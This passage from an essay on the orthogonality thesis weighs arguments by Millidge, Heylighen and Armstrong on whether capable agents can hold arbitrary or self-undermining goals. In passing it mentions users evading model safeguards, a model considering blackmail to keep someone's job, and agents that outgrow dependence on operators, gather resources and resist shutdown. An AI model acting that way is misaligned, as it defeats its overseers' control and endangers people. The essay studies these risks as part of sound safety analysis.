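Other critics accept that goals and intelligence could be separate in principle but doubt that they will be in practice. Beren Millidge, who also co-wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, bases this argument on how engineers build AI. The orthogonality thesis is easiest to picture for an agent with separate parts for its model, goal and planning, like the AI that lsusr described, because an engineer could change the goal without changing the rest. Many learning systems have no such parts. They gradually learn which action to take in each situation, so their knowledge and goals are mixed together.

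Mixing them saves a lot of computation. Suppose a robot in a maze of 100 squares can move in four directions. A simple planner that compares every possible sequence of ten moves has to consider 4¹⁰ of them, or about a million. A robot that has learned the best move for each square only looks up one entry in a list of 100. But if the goal moves to another corner, the planner can still use its map, while the other robot has to learn a new list. Millidge concludes that full generality takes too much computation to be the normal case, and that real systems will give up some generality for efficiency.

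This argument shows that it may be difficult to change an agent's goal, but not that some goals put an agent at a disadvantage. An engineer could train a separate robot for each corner of the maze, and each would need a list of 100 moves. A robot trained to drive into walls would also need a list of 100 moves. The possibility version of the thesis requires only that such a robot could exist, not that it share its skills with a robot that avoids walls.

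Training an agent with a self-destructive goal in the real world might still be harder, because a robot that keeps breaking itself has less time to learn. An agent might also need to give up some of its early goals to become more intelligent, or only agents with certain goals might manage to improve. If so, the difficulty of changing goals would affect which ones survive as agents develop. But this would apply to any goal that didn't suit the agent's new abilities, whether or not it was self-destructive.

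Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and calls the separation of intelligence and values "highly unrealistic". He argues that an intelligent agent faces far too many possibilities to consider. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, and a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could check them all, so the agent has to ignore nearly everything and focus on what is relevant. Heylighen holds that values do this filtering. Animals notice food and danger because these matter to their survival, and language models favour continuations that human writers would find sensible.

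He therefore thinks that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. An AI that judged everything by the number of paperclips would have to deal with the full, vast range of possibilities. Its obsession would also make it less creative and confine it to a narrow niche.

Heylighen is surely right that an intelligent agent needs a filter, but goals other than human values or survival can supply one. A chess program learns to ignore moves that won't help it win. Programs also play well at losing chess, a variant in which players win by getting rid of all their own pieces. These programs filter moves just as severely, but keep the ones an ordinary chess program would throw away. A paperclip-maker could likewise learn what is relevant to paperclips, which would include a great deal about people and machines.

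His argument applies better to language models, which learn from human writing. But he acknowledges that users can get round a model's safeguards, and that a model trying to help someone keep their job might think of blackmailing the boss. These examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that harmful steps will never occur to a language model. A fact about language models also wouldn't rule out other designs that could keep their goals and skills apart.

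### Goals that last with help

A goal that would soon destroy an agent can last much longer if the agent protects itself in order to keep pursuing the goal, or if others maintain the agent. Yudkowsky notes that people working for the aliens wouldn't forget to eat, because starving would stop them from making paperclips. The patient damage-seeker limits its injuries for a similar reason. To protect itself, an agent has to look far enough ahead and know what it needs, but it doesn't have to do either if other people maintain it.

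Today's AI systems depend on people to keep the power on and the processors cool. Heylighen says this work plays no role in the AI's decisions, so such a system can have a goal that takes no account of its own upkeep.

The damage-seeker with a discount factor of 0.99 shows how much difference outside help can make. Suppose that after 98 out of every 100 fatal injuries, operators rebuild it by the next step with its goal intact:

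| | No help | Operators rebuild it 98 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best damage per step | 0.14 | 1 |
| Expected life in steps | 99 | 100 |
| Expected discounted damage | 7.1 | 50 |
| Expected number of rebuilds | 0 | 49 |

The agent no longer has a reason to be careful, yet it lasts about as long as before. If the operators left and it didn't change its behaviour, it could expect to last only two more steps. Its goal therefore persists because of what the operators want, although they needn't want damage for its own sake. A company that tests protective equipment, for example, might pay for a robot that throws itself down the stairs.

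Operators can preserve an AI's goal as well as its hardware. Armstrong argues that designers who want an AI to pursue a certain goal will do everything they can to stop that goal from drifting. They might keep backups, test the AI regularly and retrain it when its behaviour changes. They might also delete an AI whose goal is stable because it is useless or too expensive. Heylighen says that people select technologies for their usefulness. A useful agent need not be able to survive alone, so people may choose a robot that destroys itself over one that looks after itself.

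The two kinds of protection can conflict. An agent that knows it depends on its operators, and wants to survive as a means to its goal, has a reason to keep them willing to help. It may also have a reason to learn to do without them. If it succeeds, it will no longer need a goal that they approve of.

### What excluding a goal would buy

Even if someone proved that no capable agent could keep seeking pain or unlimited surprise, the proof wouldn't apply to an agent that wanted paperclips. Making paperclips doesn't damage the agent or make the goal harder to keep, and it could harm people who were in the way. The proof also wouldn't rule out an agent that wanted a limited amount of surprise, and such an agent might take over many laboratories to get it.

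Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which the orthogonality thesis could fail for AIs that people build. "Incompleteness" means that some goals are unavailable, while "convergence" means that all superintelligent AIs would end up with one of a small set of goals. The existence of self-undermining goals could at most show incompleteness. Armstrong finds convergence much less plausible, because it would have to happen even when designers expected it and tried to prevent it.

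Convergence would make AI safer only if the shared goals were good for people. Land expects AIs to want only greater intelligence, but such an AI could find as many uses for the Earth's resources as a paperclip-maker could. Taylor says her view doesn't imply that superintelligent AIs would be morally good. In a comment on her essay, Wei Dai argues that aligning AI with human values is as important as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values.

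*Paperclips Can't Fight Back* suggests that the choice of goal may matter less than people fear if AIs with many different goals would all fill the universe with varied, individual minds. Commenters reply that these minds might feel nothing, or might live in constant anxiety or torment because that helps produce paperclips. One commenter would prefer an empty universe to one full of anxious paperclip-makers.

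The goals left after excluding self-undermining ones could even be more dangerous on average than the full set. In an invented example, 10 of 100 possible goals soon end the agent. If 1 of those 10 and 45 of the other 90 are dangerous to people, then 46 per cent of all the goals are dangerous, but 50 per cent of the lasting ones are. There is reason to expect a real difference in this direction. An agent that soon ends itself usually has less time to do harm, which is why Goldstein and Robinson proposed shutdown as a goal for safe AI. An agent that lasts has more reason to gather resources and resist anyone who might switch it off.

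The arguments against pain-seeking concern agents that seek their own pain or injury, and they don't apply to an agent that wants others to suffer. Armstrong describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate the plans of one particular person. He imagines it continuing to ruin that person's country after their death, because they would have hated that most. This goal doesn't require the anti-agent to harm itself, and gives it good reason to stay in working order.
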